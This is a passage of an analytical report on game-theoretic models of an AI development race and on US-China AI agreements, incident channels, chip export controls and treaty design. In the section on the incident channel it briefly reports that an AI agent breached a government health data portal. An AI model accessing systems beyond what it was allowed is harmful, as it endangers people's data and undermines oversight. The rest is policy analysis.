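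When one state is well ahead, its rival has more to gain from racing. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and C is 2, and the leader would win nine times in ten if both states made the same choice. Equally capable states could sustain a joint pause when C is 2. Here, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races because it would accept a joint pause only if C were above about 3.7. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion".

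The model favours a moratorium in one respect, because it assumes that a state that pauses can still win later and that its superintelligence will then be perfectly safe. In practice, a pause might end before anyone had solved the control problem, which would make pausing less attractive. The 15 per cent figure is also far from settled. If the risk from racing were 5 per cent, the threshold in the top row would rise from 1.59 to 2.93, even though racing would give less of a boost.

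Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a moratorium now, but that the room is growing because experts and the public are more worried. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the Bletchley Declaration on catastrophic AI risks, which 28 countries signed later that year. Both show that concern has spread, but a government can sign a declaration and still care more about leading in AI than about avoiding a catastrophe.

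### Pacing development to match safety

A government or company could also slow AI development without stopping it. In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means developing AI slowly enough for safety research and institutions to keep up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would do this voluntarily.

Each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A safety threshold marks how much capability safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, which is between 0 and 1, so firms that race leave it behind. If D is the distance of the frontier above this threshold, the hazard, or rate at which disaster arrives, is

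$$\lambda(D) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } D \le 0 \\ \lambda_0 + \phi(D) & \text{if } D > 0 \end{cases}$$

The term φ(D) is zero at the threshold and never falls as D grows. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Until then, firm i earns

$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$$

where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r, which is above α − β.

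The simplest case has a constant hazard λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold, and two equally capable firms starting exactly on it. If both race, their profits grow at rate α − β, but they face the hazard. If both pace, they advance at speed g, so their profits grow at only g(α − β), with no risk. As multiples of the initial profit rate, the two paths are worth

$$\text{pacing: } \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)} \qquad \text{racing: } \frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}$$

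Pacing is at least as good as racing if the hazard λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). With g at 0.5 and joint profit growth α − β at 0.2, racing adds 0.1 to the growth rate, so pacing is better once the hazard exceeds 0.1 per unit of time. If the unit is a year, that threshold is about a 9.5 per cent chance of disaster each year.

This comparison shows which path is better for the two firms together. Whether each firm would stick to that path on its own depends on α and β separately. Suppose α = 0.6, β = 0.4 and r = 0.3.

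| Hazard | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.3 | Both racing and pacing |
| 0.4 | 5 | 2 | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.1, which is also the point where joint pacing becomes the better path. If one firm speeds up, the other follows immediately, so the first never builds a lead. It can only swap joint pacing for joint racing, which it won't want to do if pacing is better.

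The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, or 0.3. A firm that slows from racing to pacing loses 0.3 of its own profit growth. If its rival slows too, it regains 0.2 because the rival's products improve more slowly, so its net loss is only 0.1. At a hazard between 0.1 and 0.3, each firm prefers joint pacing but would keep racing against a rival that always races, which makes this a coordination game. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.1, joint growth would still be 0.2, but the upper cutoff would fall to 0.15. The more a lead matters compared with shared progress, the wider the range of hazards at which both firms may keep racing even though both would prefer to slow down together.

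Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If g rises to 0.8, they fall to 0.04 and 0.12. So safety research, which one capable group can supply, also makes mutual restraint easier to sustain.

Whether firms pause also depends on where they start. A firm that is ahead may have to wait for its rival to catch up before the two pace their development together, which a government proud of its lead would find hard to accept. If the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, the firms stay in danger throughout a pause and may decide that pausing isn't worthwhile. In the example, at a hazard of 0.2, two level firms would pause rather than keep racing only if safety could catch up within about 1.6 units of time.

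Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, so a government that also counted the deaths of its citizens would be more willing to pace. But a government might also value military superiority, which would raise α and β and make the race harder to leave.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

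Firms usually have stronger AI in their laboratories than the public has seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't observe the capability. A firm that promises to pace can then race in secret for L units of time. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm that cheated has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps for as long as both race.

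In the example with a hazard of 0.2, pacing is worth 5, while cheating is worth about 4.5 if the lag is 2 and about 5.5 if it is 4. The longest lag at which firms would keep their promise is the one that makes pacing and cheating worth the same.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 5.5 |

At a hazard of 0.3 or more, firms can keep pacing however long the lag, because racing is too dangerous even with a lead. Secrecy is most harmful when the danger is only moderately greater than the gain from racing. Joint racing is an equilibrium for every lag, so openness makes pacing possible but doesn't ensure that firms choose it.

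The calculation also assumes that the firms would race forever once one discovered that the other had cheated. Barrett's objection to such threats applies here, since both firms may prefer to go back to pacing. If a firm expects its rival to forgive it, cheating is worthwhile at shorter lags than the table suggests.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator work inside them and report on unreleased models. They name METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. Quick news that a firm has broken a promise can discourage the breach, because other firms can respond. In the 2016 model, knowing more about rivals made teams take more risks, since information about who is ahead can encourage a gamble, but those teams chose their safety level once and could not respond to what others did later.

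Fast progress makes any remaining lag more serious. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, for example, it would almost triple during a six-month lag. If evaluators also can't measure a model's capability exactly, a firm could exceed an agreed limit for some time before the evidence was clear, which would affect pacing much as a longer lag would. An agreement would therefore need a margin for measurement error, or limits on something easier to observe than capability.

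### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The September model assumes that both firms know where the safety threshold is. In *Racing to Ruin*, written two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh examine a race towards an unknown threshold. Developing more advanced technology may trigger the disaster at any moment. A firm that stops can safely keep using what it has, but it cannot resume development.

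If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, the race always ends no later than the point where the hazard rises to equal the percentage gain in profits from further progress. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

That is more encouraging than Barrett's finding that an uncertain threshold ruins coordination. In Barrett's climate model, 20 countries share the benefit of each unit of effort and one country's effort barely changes the risk, whereas in the AI race the leading firm determines the whole risk. A firm that carries on alone bears the danger itself and can't rely on its rival's restraint to protect it. Fudenberg and Koh say the argument extends to more than two firms, but each has to trust that all the others will see a firm stop and respond.

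The result weakens if firms take too long to detect that a rival has stopped. Then a firm that stops can't expect its rival to follow in time, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. The result also depends on trust, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is intermediate, the firms may stop at once or race to the end. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

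Faster detection doesn't always help in this version, because it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting to see whether its rival stops first. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in detection can therefore remove the equilibrium in which both firms stop early, though a further improvement restores it. Firms are strongly tempted to wait because stopping is permanent. An agreement that lets a firm resume if its rival doesn't stop would make stopping first less risky.

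Differing beliefs may be a greater obstacle than an unknown threshold. In the September model, a firm that races always gets at least what it would get if both firms raced. If one firm puts the hazard at 0.2 and the other at 0.05, the second expects 6.7 from racing and 5 from pacing, so pacing fails however worried the first firm is. Whether restraint can last therefore depends on the most optimistic developer near the frontier. Abraham and colleagues leave differing beliefs for future work, as do Roussel and colleagues, although the thresholds in both papers depend on how governments judge the danger. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lets readers enter their own estimates, including the probability of doom, and two governments that entered different numbers could be in different games.

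A single firm's uncertainty about the hazard can also favour racing. Suppose a firm thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 0.3. The average, 0.15, is above the 0.1 at which pacing becomes better. But racing is worth 10 if there is no hazard and 2.5 if the hazard is 0.3, an average of 6.25, compared with 5 for pacing. The firm races because it would enjoy the gains for a long time if the danger did not exist. This assumes that the firm learns nothing along the way. If a pause could reveal which hazard is correct, waiting would be worth more.

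Firms may also disagree about how far safety has advanced. A firm that thinks the safety threshold is still above the frontier will keep developing at full speed and sincerely believe it is pacing. A rival that puts the threshold lower will think the first firm is cheating and start to race. To settle the dispute, the firms would need to agree, before either reaches the threshold, on a test of whether existing safeguards can control the model. Independent measurements of capability would not be enough, because the firms may already agree on how capable the model is.

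## What governments have agreed on AI so far

Governments have tried to agree on how much risk from an AI model is too much. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union promised to work out common thresholds for severe risk in time for a summit in Paris the following February, but that summit ended without any.

Barrett's thesis would lead us to expect that failure. If states are bad at enforcement, we would expect them to agree first on measures that each is willing to take anyway, or once others do, and last on measures that require giving up an advantage, where the temptation to cheat is greatest. States usually lose little by sharing information, and a common practice often suits everyone who adopts it.

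| Agreement | Who takes part | What it mainly requires | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, 2023–26 | From 27 to more than 80 countries | Sharing information | None |
| Network of AI institutes, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Sharing information and common test methods | None |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | European states, the EU, the United States and others | A common practice: protecting human rights where AI is used | Binds those that ratify |
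| Incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Sharing information | None announced |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States and China | A common practice: human involvement in major military decisions | None, and unwritten |
| UN decision on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | States at a UN arms conference | Drafting rules that could make states give up an advantage | Undecided |

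None of these agreements obliges anyone to hold back at the frontier.

### Declarations, test methods and a treaty

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The signatories promised to identify the risks together and left each government to choose its own policies. The summit that produced the declaration also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the research that gives governments a common account of the dangers. Reading the same evidence takes governments little effort, and it could help with harder agreements later, because one government that thinks the danger is small can be enough to prevent joint restraint.

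Governments have sometimes refused even agreements that require this little of them. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris in 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. Free riding can't explain the refusal, because signing would not have slowed either country in the AI race. Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, so the United States objected to the direction of the policy. A year later, in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed another voluntary declaration.

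Ten AI safety and security institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, formed an international network in November 2024. Its members include the American, British, Japanese and EU institutes, but no Chinese one. They run joint tests and compare methods, and a common method becomes more useful as more institutes adopt it. These common methods are the closest thing in AI to a technical standard that countries follow without penalties. But an institute can adopt a test without its government acting on a model that fails it.

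The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the only treaty in the table. Its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires parties to ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. China took no part in the negotiations. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including three by members of the Council.

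The convention's duties are binding but leave out most of what matters for an AI race. The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also largely exempts research on unreleased systems. Governments can apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or take other measures of their own. Parties report to one another on what they have done but face no penalty for doing little.

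### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 (Asia Financial, *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*). On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the talks left out American export controls on chips, the subject that would have required one side to make a concession.

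At the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit that week, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue and had held a first session during trade talks a few days earlier, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

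Neither text defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would be serious enough or what each side would tell the other. In interviews with VOA, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said he expected one trigger to be an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in the other country, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

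A government may report such an accident to protect itself. Suppose that admitting it does 1 unit of harm through embarrassment and exposed secrets. If the government stays silent, there is a 10 per cent chance that the other side traces the intrusion, mistakes it for an attack and retaliates, doing 30 units of harm. The expected harm from silence is then 3 units, so the government does better to report the accident, even if it doubts that its rival would do the same. If the chance of retaliation is only 2 per cent, the expected harm from silence is 0.6 units and the government keeps quiet. The channel should therefore work best for accidents that the other country would notice anyway. Governments are much less likely to use it to report a near miss inside a laboratory, from which both countries might learn more about the danger.

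Governments also have to know about an accident before they can report it. Triolo pointed out that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. In Australia, for example, an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age.

Chinese negotiators seem to think that sharing information may need some enforcement too. Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* describes an agenda that a social media account of the Chinese state broadcaster published on 2 October. The agenda proposed a common scale for AI risks and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail. It also called for China and the United States to settle what would happen if either failed to report, and for the mechanism to be more than a verbal promise.

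By mid-November the channel was still not operating, and the two governments relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent had said talks around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen would address the alert channel and the sharing of methods for testing AI. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, and the main announcement afterwards concerned military AI. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next formal dialogue. As of early December, neither government appears to have published any result from that dialogue or said that the channel is working.

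### Human control of military AI

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. The understanding widened one from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time China had said so, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

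The Lima statement probably required no change from either country, because a leader gains very little by letting a machine start a nuclear war. In conventional fighting, however, the side that decides faster may win. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that China's army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. If each army is content to wait for human decisions as long as the other does, the two governments have a coordination game. If each would want the faster system even when the other waits, they have a prisoners' dilemma, and an understanding between leaders won't be enough to make them wait.

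It is hard to tell how much the leaders agreed on, partly because no written statement after the meeting included the understanding. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account refers to keeping AI under human control but mentions no limits on military systems. The article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. An officer who approves hundreds of machine-selected targets in an hour takes part in the decision but has little control over it. Neither government could easily see how the other's officers use their systems, and neither has published a way to check.

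Bessent described the understanding as separate from the race, telling CNBC that "there's nothing to do with competition" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That supports the prediction, since the two governments agreed on a matter that at least one of them did not think would make it lose a lead. Both continue to develop military AI. In September the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

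Talks at the United Nations could lead to a more demanding agreement. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at an arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. Governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

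The conference works by consensus, so any state that values these weapons can hold out for weaker terms. Governments took 13 years to start drafting, whereas the United States and China announced their incident channel within a week of Bessent's proposal. This difference in speed fits the prediction, but it isn't a clean test because a channel between two countries is simpler in many ways than rules for all of them.

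### Calls to slow down, and the American refusal

Some of the people who build frontier AI want governments to do more. In July 2026, employees of frontier companies issued a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing in September. In a November essay, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligence and urged researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared Wang's essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

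These appeals are evidence of concern within the companies, but employees can't commit their employers, and a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. A government could bind every developer in its own country, but it would still want to know what developers elsewhere were doing, which is why the American and Chinese positions matter so much.

Trump rejected a slowdown on the day both governments confirmed the dialogue. "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes", he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said others wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead, and he estimated its lead over China at a year or more. Three days later, he said he did not want to govern AI jointly with Xi because that would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their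 Chinese competitors.

Trump sounded more open after Shenzhen. He spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, but not if these would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also said that whoever wins in AI "wins". A government that believes this is in a prisoners' dilemma. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that is well ahead can be willing to pause even when its rival is not.

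American actions in November matched the competitive side of these remarks. Four days before the leaders met, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, including from theft and smuggling. The next day, the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. After the September summit, Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought its limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

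### Whether easy agreements are evidence of coordination

The order of the agreements fits Barrett's thesis, but another possible explanation is that governments signed what was easy. High compliance with undemanding promises would tell us little, as it does with undemanding environmental treaties, and nobody has measured compliance with most of the AI agreements.

The two explanations differ over what the agreements change. The tanker standard changed which ships owners bought, and no agreement on AI has yet had a similar effect. The institutes' common test methods might, if governments banned the sale of models that fail the tests. The incident channel would show promise if one country reported an accident that the other would not have discovered. Until something like this happens, the AI record is much stronger evidence that states avoid agreements needing enforcement than that coordination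 can replace those agreements.

Small agreements may still make larger ones possible. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about risk was the "low-hanging fruit", and Melanie Sisson of Brookings thought even a modest agreement in November could be a foundation for later cooperation. A shared scale for incidents, for instance, would help governments judge whether a rival was developing AI dangerously. But governments may get used to a weak first agreement, as groups did in van Huyck and colleagues' experiments.

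In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that gradual progress will be enough. They observe that most existing efforts go no further than transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint. In their view, the United States has no incentive to limit its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Rapid progress may therefore have to wait for a crisis that makes inaction too damaging, such as a financial collapse caused by AI or a loss of control over an AI system.

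Wilkinson and colleagues support this with earlier disasters, including the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 and the financial crisis of 2007–08. Only five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. But that is an agreement to share information, much like the incident channel, and the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. The financial crisis is a better example of governments accepting real costs, because the Basel III rules made banks hold more capital. National regulators could apply those rules to their own banks, though, and a safer banking system at home was worth having even if other countries moved more slowly.

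A crisis can convince governments that AI is more dangerous than they thought, which would help if they are racing because they underestimate the risk. But it doesn't make a lead in AI less valuable, and a government might respond to an accident by trying harder to stay ahead of a rival it now considers reckless. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises have not reliably produced good governance, and they treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. The worst AI disaster might also leave nobody able to negotiate.

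They therefore want governments to prepare before a crisis by drafting treaties that states could adopt quickly, agreeing on which risks are unacceptable, and giving the AI institutes formal powers to respond. They also recommend creating ways to shut models down and direct communication lines between governments. They find that responses to past crises worked best when institutions and monitoring already existed. By that reasoning, the United States and China should now get their incident channel working and test it with exercises, even if at first it carries only news that each would have learned anyway.

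## Push and pull incentives for an AI agreement

Sharing information about accidents gives neither the United States nor China a reason to limit its development of the most advanced AI. If limiting development is a prisoner's dilemma, negotiators have to change what each country gains by joining an agreement, as they did for CFCs by banning trade with non-members and creating a fund to help developing countries comply. Researchers have proposed several AI agreements meant to do this.

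### Whose membership matters

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the United States and China the first members of an executive council that would run the agreement. MIRI is an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Other states with power over AI development could join later, but the draft keeps membership small so that the council can act quickly.

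A few more countries matter because their companies help produce AI chips. In a post about countries outside the proposed treaty, MIRI describes how few companies the supply chain depends on. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch the smallest circuits. Two Korean companies and one American company dominate production of the fast memory the chips need.

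A coalition of China, the United States and its close allies could therefore make it almost impossible for anyone else to produce the best AI hardware. The coalition would be less secure without China, which is trying to reproduce every step of the supply chain, though MIRI thinks progress is slow. Kyle Chan of Brookings described the same effort, from chips to applications, in testimony to a congressional committee. Chan (2026) also said that Chinese policymakers want AI to boost many industries and are not aiming for AGI. If that is right, China would give up less under a treaty that restricted only frontier AI than under one that restricted AI in general.

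### What members could receive

The obvious pull incentive is access to computing power. MIRI's proposal would let members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, with technical help and lower costs for poorer countries. Other proposals offer a share in a joint research laboratory or in AI's wider benefits. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed these proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and judged benefit sharing and trade the most promising incentives.

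Unlike the Montreal Protocol's payments, these benefits can undermine the treaty. Chips delivered for medical research can also train a frontier model, whereas money from the fund to switch a factory away from CFCs doesn't make the factory better at producing them. Negotiators can reduce this danger by offering benefits that they can take back. For example, instead of receiving chips that it would keep, a country could rent time on a supervised cluster and lose access the day it breaks the rules.

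That works for smaller states that want to use AI but don't plan to lead in it. China is less likely to accept dependence on a cluster that the United States could switch off, and an incentive may be worth very little if the recipient distrusts it. China has already been wary of a simpler offer. In January 2026 the United States set terms for selling China Nvidia's H200 chip, and reportedly allowed each approved customer to buy up to 75,000. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing, and the US government took a share of the revenue. According to Fudan University, the terms increased Chinese fears that someone would tamper with the chips or install a back door.

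### Export controls as a penalty

The United States already withholds its most advanced chips from China, and on 16 November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Barik explains in *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy* that foreign data centres now need American authorisation to receive the chips if they provide a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Existing data centres have 90 days to get licences. Exporters also need licences to ship chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion.

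The rule addresses a large gap in the earlier controls. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had gone to data centres used by Chinese AI companies. Smuggling is a separate problem. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that American agencies are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, on suspicion of diverting chips to China.

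American chip controls make China's AI development slower and more expensive, but they don't give China a reason to join an agreement, because joining wouldn't end the controls. A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade ban by meeting the treaty's limits, but the chip controls apply to China however cautiously it develops AI.

Some supporters of the controls want them for a different purpose. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic argued that acting now against evasion of the controls and the copying of American models could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China, and that such a lead would also help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. It may help with talks, but a government can't use the controls to keep a permanent lead and also offer to give them up in exchange for Chinese restraint.

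### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, designed a penalty that a country could end by complying. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, and not individual companies, against minimum safety standards. To qualify, a country would have to license three kinds of activity:

- developing and deploying frontier models, for example those that take more than 10²⁴ operations to train
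- running an AI company that trains models above a certain size
- operating a large data centre, for example one with more than 1,000 advanced chips

Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and would not export chips or other AI inputs to those countries. National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would have less opportunity to learn the companies' secrets. The scheme would not cover military AI. Trager and colleagues modelled the scheme on the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and money laundering.

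The scheme also gives members a reason to carry out the penalty, because a country would have to enforce the trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. Suppose trade with an uncertified country is worth 2 to a member and trade with the other members is worth 10. The member would give up the 2 to keep the 10, even if it cared nothing for the treaty's purpose. But trade with the other members is worth that much only if the large markets stay in. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left, others could follow and the strict version might collapse.

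More than three years later, no such organisation exists. The European Union's AI Act resembles the import half of the scheme, because it keeps systems that break its rules out of the EU market. American chip controls resemble the export half, but they depend on where a company is based rather than on how well its government regulates AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) revived the idea by proposing a coalition of democracies that would restrict uncertified AI services at their digital borders. Such a coalition might raise standards among companies that want to sell to its members, but it would leave out China, one of the two countries whose restraint matters most.

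An import ban would also be hard to enforce. Customs officers can't inspect an online service at a port, and AI is becoming part of so many products that tracing it would be as difficult as tracing the carbon dioxide emitted in making them. A ban limited to AI services and chips would be easier to enforce but would cover less trade.

### When a harsher penalty backfires

The agreement also needs a penalty for members who break its rules. A higher penalty discourages cheating, but it can also discourage states from joining if inspectors sometimes punish innocent members.

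Let V be the value of membership, C the cost of following the rules, G the extra advantage from secretly breaking them, and F the penalty. A cheater pays the penalty with probability d, and an honest member pays it by mistake with probability h. Staying out is worth 0. Following the rules is worth V − C − hF and cheating is worth V + G − dF, so a country joins and complies only if

$$\frac{G+C}{d-h} < F < \frac{V-C}{h}$$

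If V is 5, C is 2, G is 4, d is 0.5 and h is 0.1, the penalty has to be between 15 and 30.

| Penalty | Joining and complying | Joining and cheating | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 | Join and cheat |
| 20 | 1 | −1 | Join and comply |
| 40 | −1 | −11 | Stay out |

If inspectors caught only a quarter of cheaters, it would take a penalty above 40 to deter cheating, and no honest country would join on those terms. Better evidence could solve this problem, though a harsher penalty couldn't. If the rate of mistakes were halved to 0.05, any penalty between 30 and 60 would deter cheating and still let honest countries gain from joining.

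A penalty that works for a large treaty can also make a small one fail. If membership were worth only 3 because few countries had joined, honest countries would accept a penalty of at most 10, which is too low to stop cheating. Negotiators could start with mild penalties and raise them as membership grows, though the mild penalties would give early members more reason to cheat.

### Why smaller states can't replace a large one

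The tipping point in the earlier trade example depended only on how many countries had joined, because all 20 were alike. For an AI agreement, it matters which countries have joined.

Suppose that two large states each account for 45 per cent of world trade in AI chips and services, and that five smaller states account for 2 per cent each. Only the large states can build frontier AI. They face the earlier prisoners' dilemma, in which each gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 1 if it holds back alone. A smaller state gets 3 if both large states hold back and 2 otherwise, and joining the agreement lowers its payoff by 0.5. Members and outsiders don't trade with each other, and every percentage point of lost trade lowers a country's payoff by 0.04.

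| Other countries already in | Large state joins | Large state stays out | Smaller state joins | Smaller state stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 2 | −2.42 | 2 |
| All the smaller ones | −0.8 | 1.6 | −2.1 | 1.68 |
| One large one | 2.6 | 2.2 | −0.62 | 0.2 |
| One large one and all the smaller ones | 3 | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.12 |
| Both large ones | – | – | 2.18 | −0.6 |

Even if all five smaller states join, a large state does better by staying out. The smaller states' trade would have to equal 70 per cent of current world trade, instead of 10 per cent, before one large state would join without the other. The smaller states won't join if only one large state does, because they would lose their trade with the other. Once both large states are in, every smaller state wants to join.

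The smaller states are still useful at that stage. A large state gains 0.4 by joining if only the other large state is in the treaty, but 1.2 if the smaller states are in it too. The larger gain makes it less likely to leave if its costs rise.

In practice, trade shares understate the importance of a few countries. The Netherlands has a small economy, but a treaty without it would lose control over the machines that make advanced chips. Having such a country in the treaty can make it harder for outsiders to race, but it doesn't make either large state hold back.

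### What should bring the treaty into force

If the treaty in this example took effect after any five ratifications, the five smaller states could bring it into effect and get −2.1 each. The first large state to ratify would also take a risk. Requiring both large states to ratify before the treaty takes effect solves both problems. The first large state to ratify then risks nothing, and the second gets at least 2.6 by ratifying, compared with 2 if the treaty never takes effect.

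An AI treaty may do better to name the countries that must ratify it than to require ratification by countries with a given share of the market. If the United States and its allies controlled three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, a two-thirds rule like the Montreal Protocol's would let the treaty take effect without China. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty named the governments that had to ratify it before it could take effect. But each named country can demand concessions in return for joining. China, for example, might ask for an end to chip controls.

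Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional AI safety treaty that would let companies keep developing AI until government safety institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk. The institutes would set a threshold for training computation and audit every model above it. Governments would have to stop the development of any model that failed the audit.

A conditional promise to pause is easier to make than a promise to pause immediately, because a government that thinks AI is safe expects never to have to stop. That could help governments that disagree about the danger sign the same text, but they would disagree again later over whether a model had failed. The British institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Institutes might also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries, and each might be lenient with its national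 champion.

Scholefield and colleagues say that the treaty would need both the United States and China to work, but their recommendations don't include a rule for when it enters into force. Negotiators could combine the two triggers, so that ratification by both countries starts the audits and a failed audit starts the pause. Neither country would then have to stop building a model while the other remained outside the treaty and free to continue.

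### What each side can check

A promise to pause is worth little if the other side can't tell whether the pause is happening. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four checks:

- Companies trained their declared models in the way they claim.
- Those models have the properties that the rules require.
- Known data centres are not doing undeclared work.
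- No one is running a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

Baker and colleagues drew on a review of earlier research and 18 interviews with experts to identify six methods that could work even against a government determined to hide what it was doing.

| Method | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What a chip has been running | Chips may need replacing, and buyers may distrust the maker |
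| Devices that read traffic between chips | Work that differs from what a company declared | Nobody has yet solved the analysis |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Computing power missing from the declared total | Needs separate trusted computers to check the claims |
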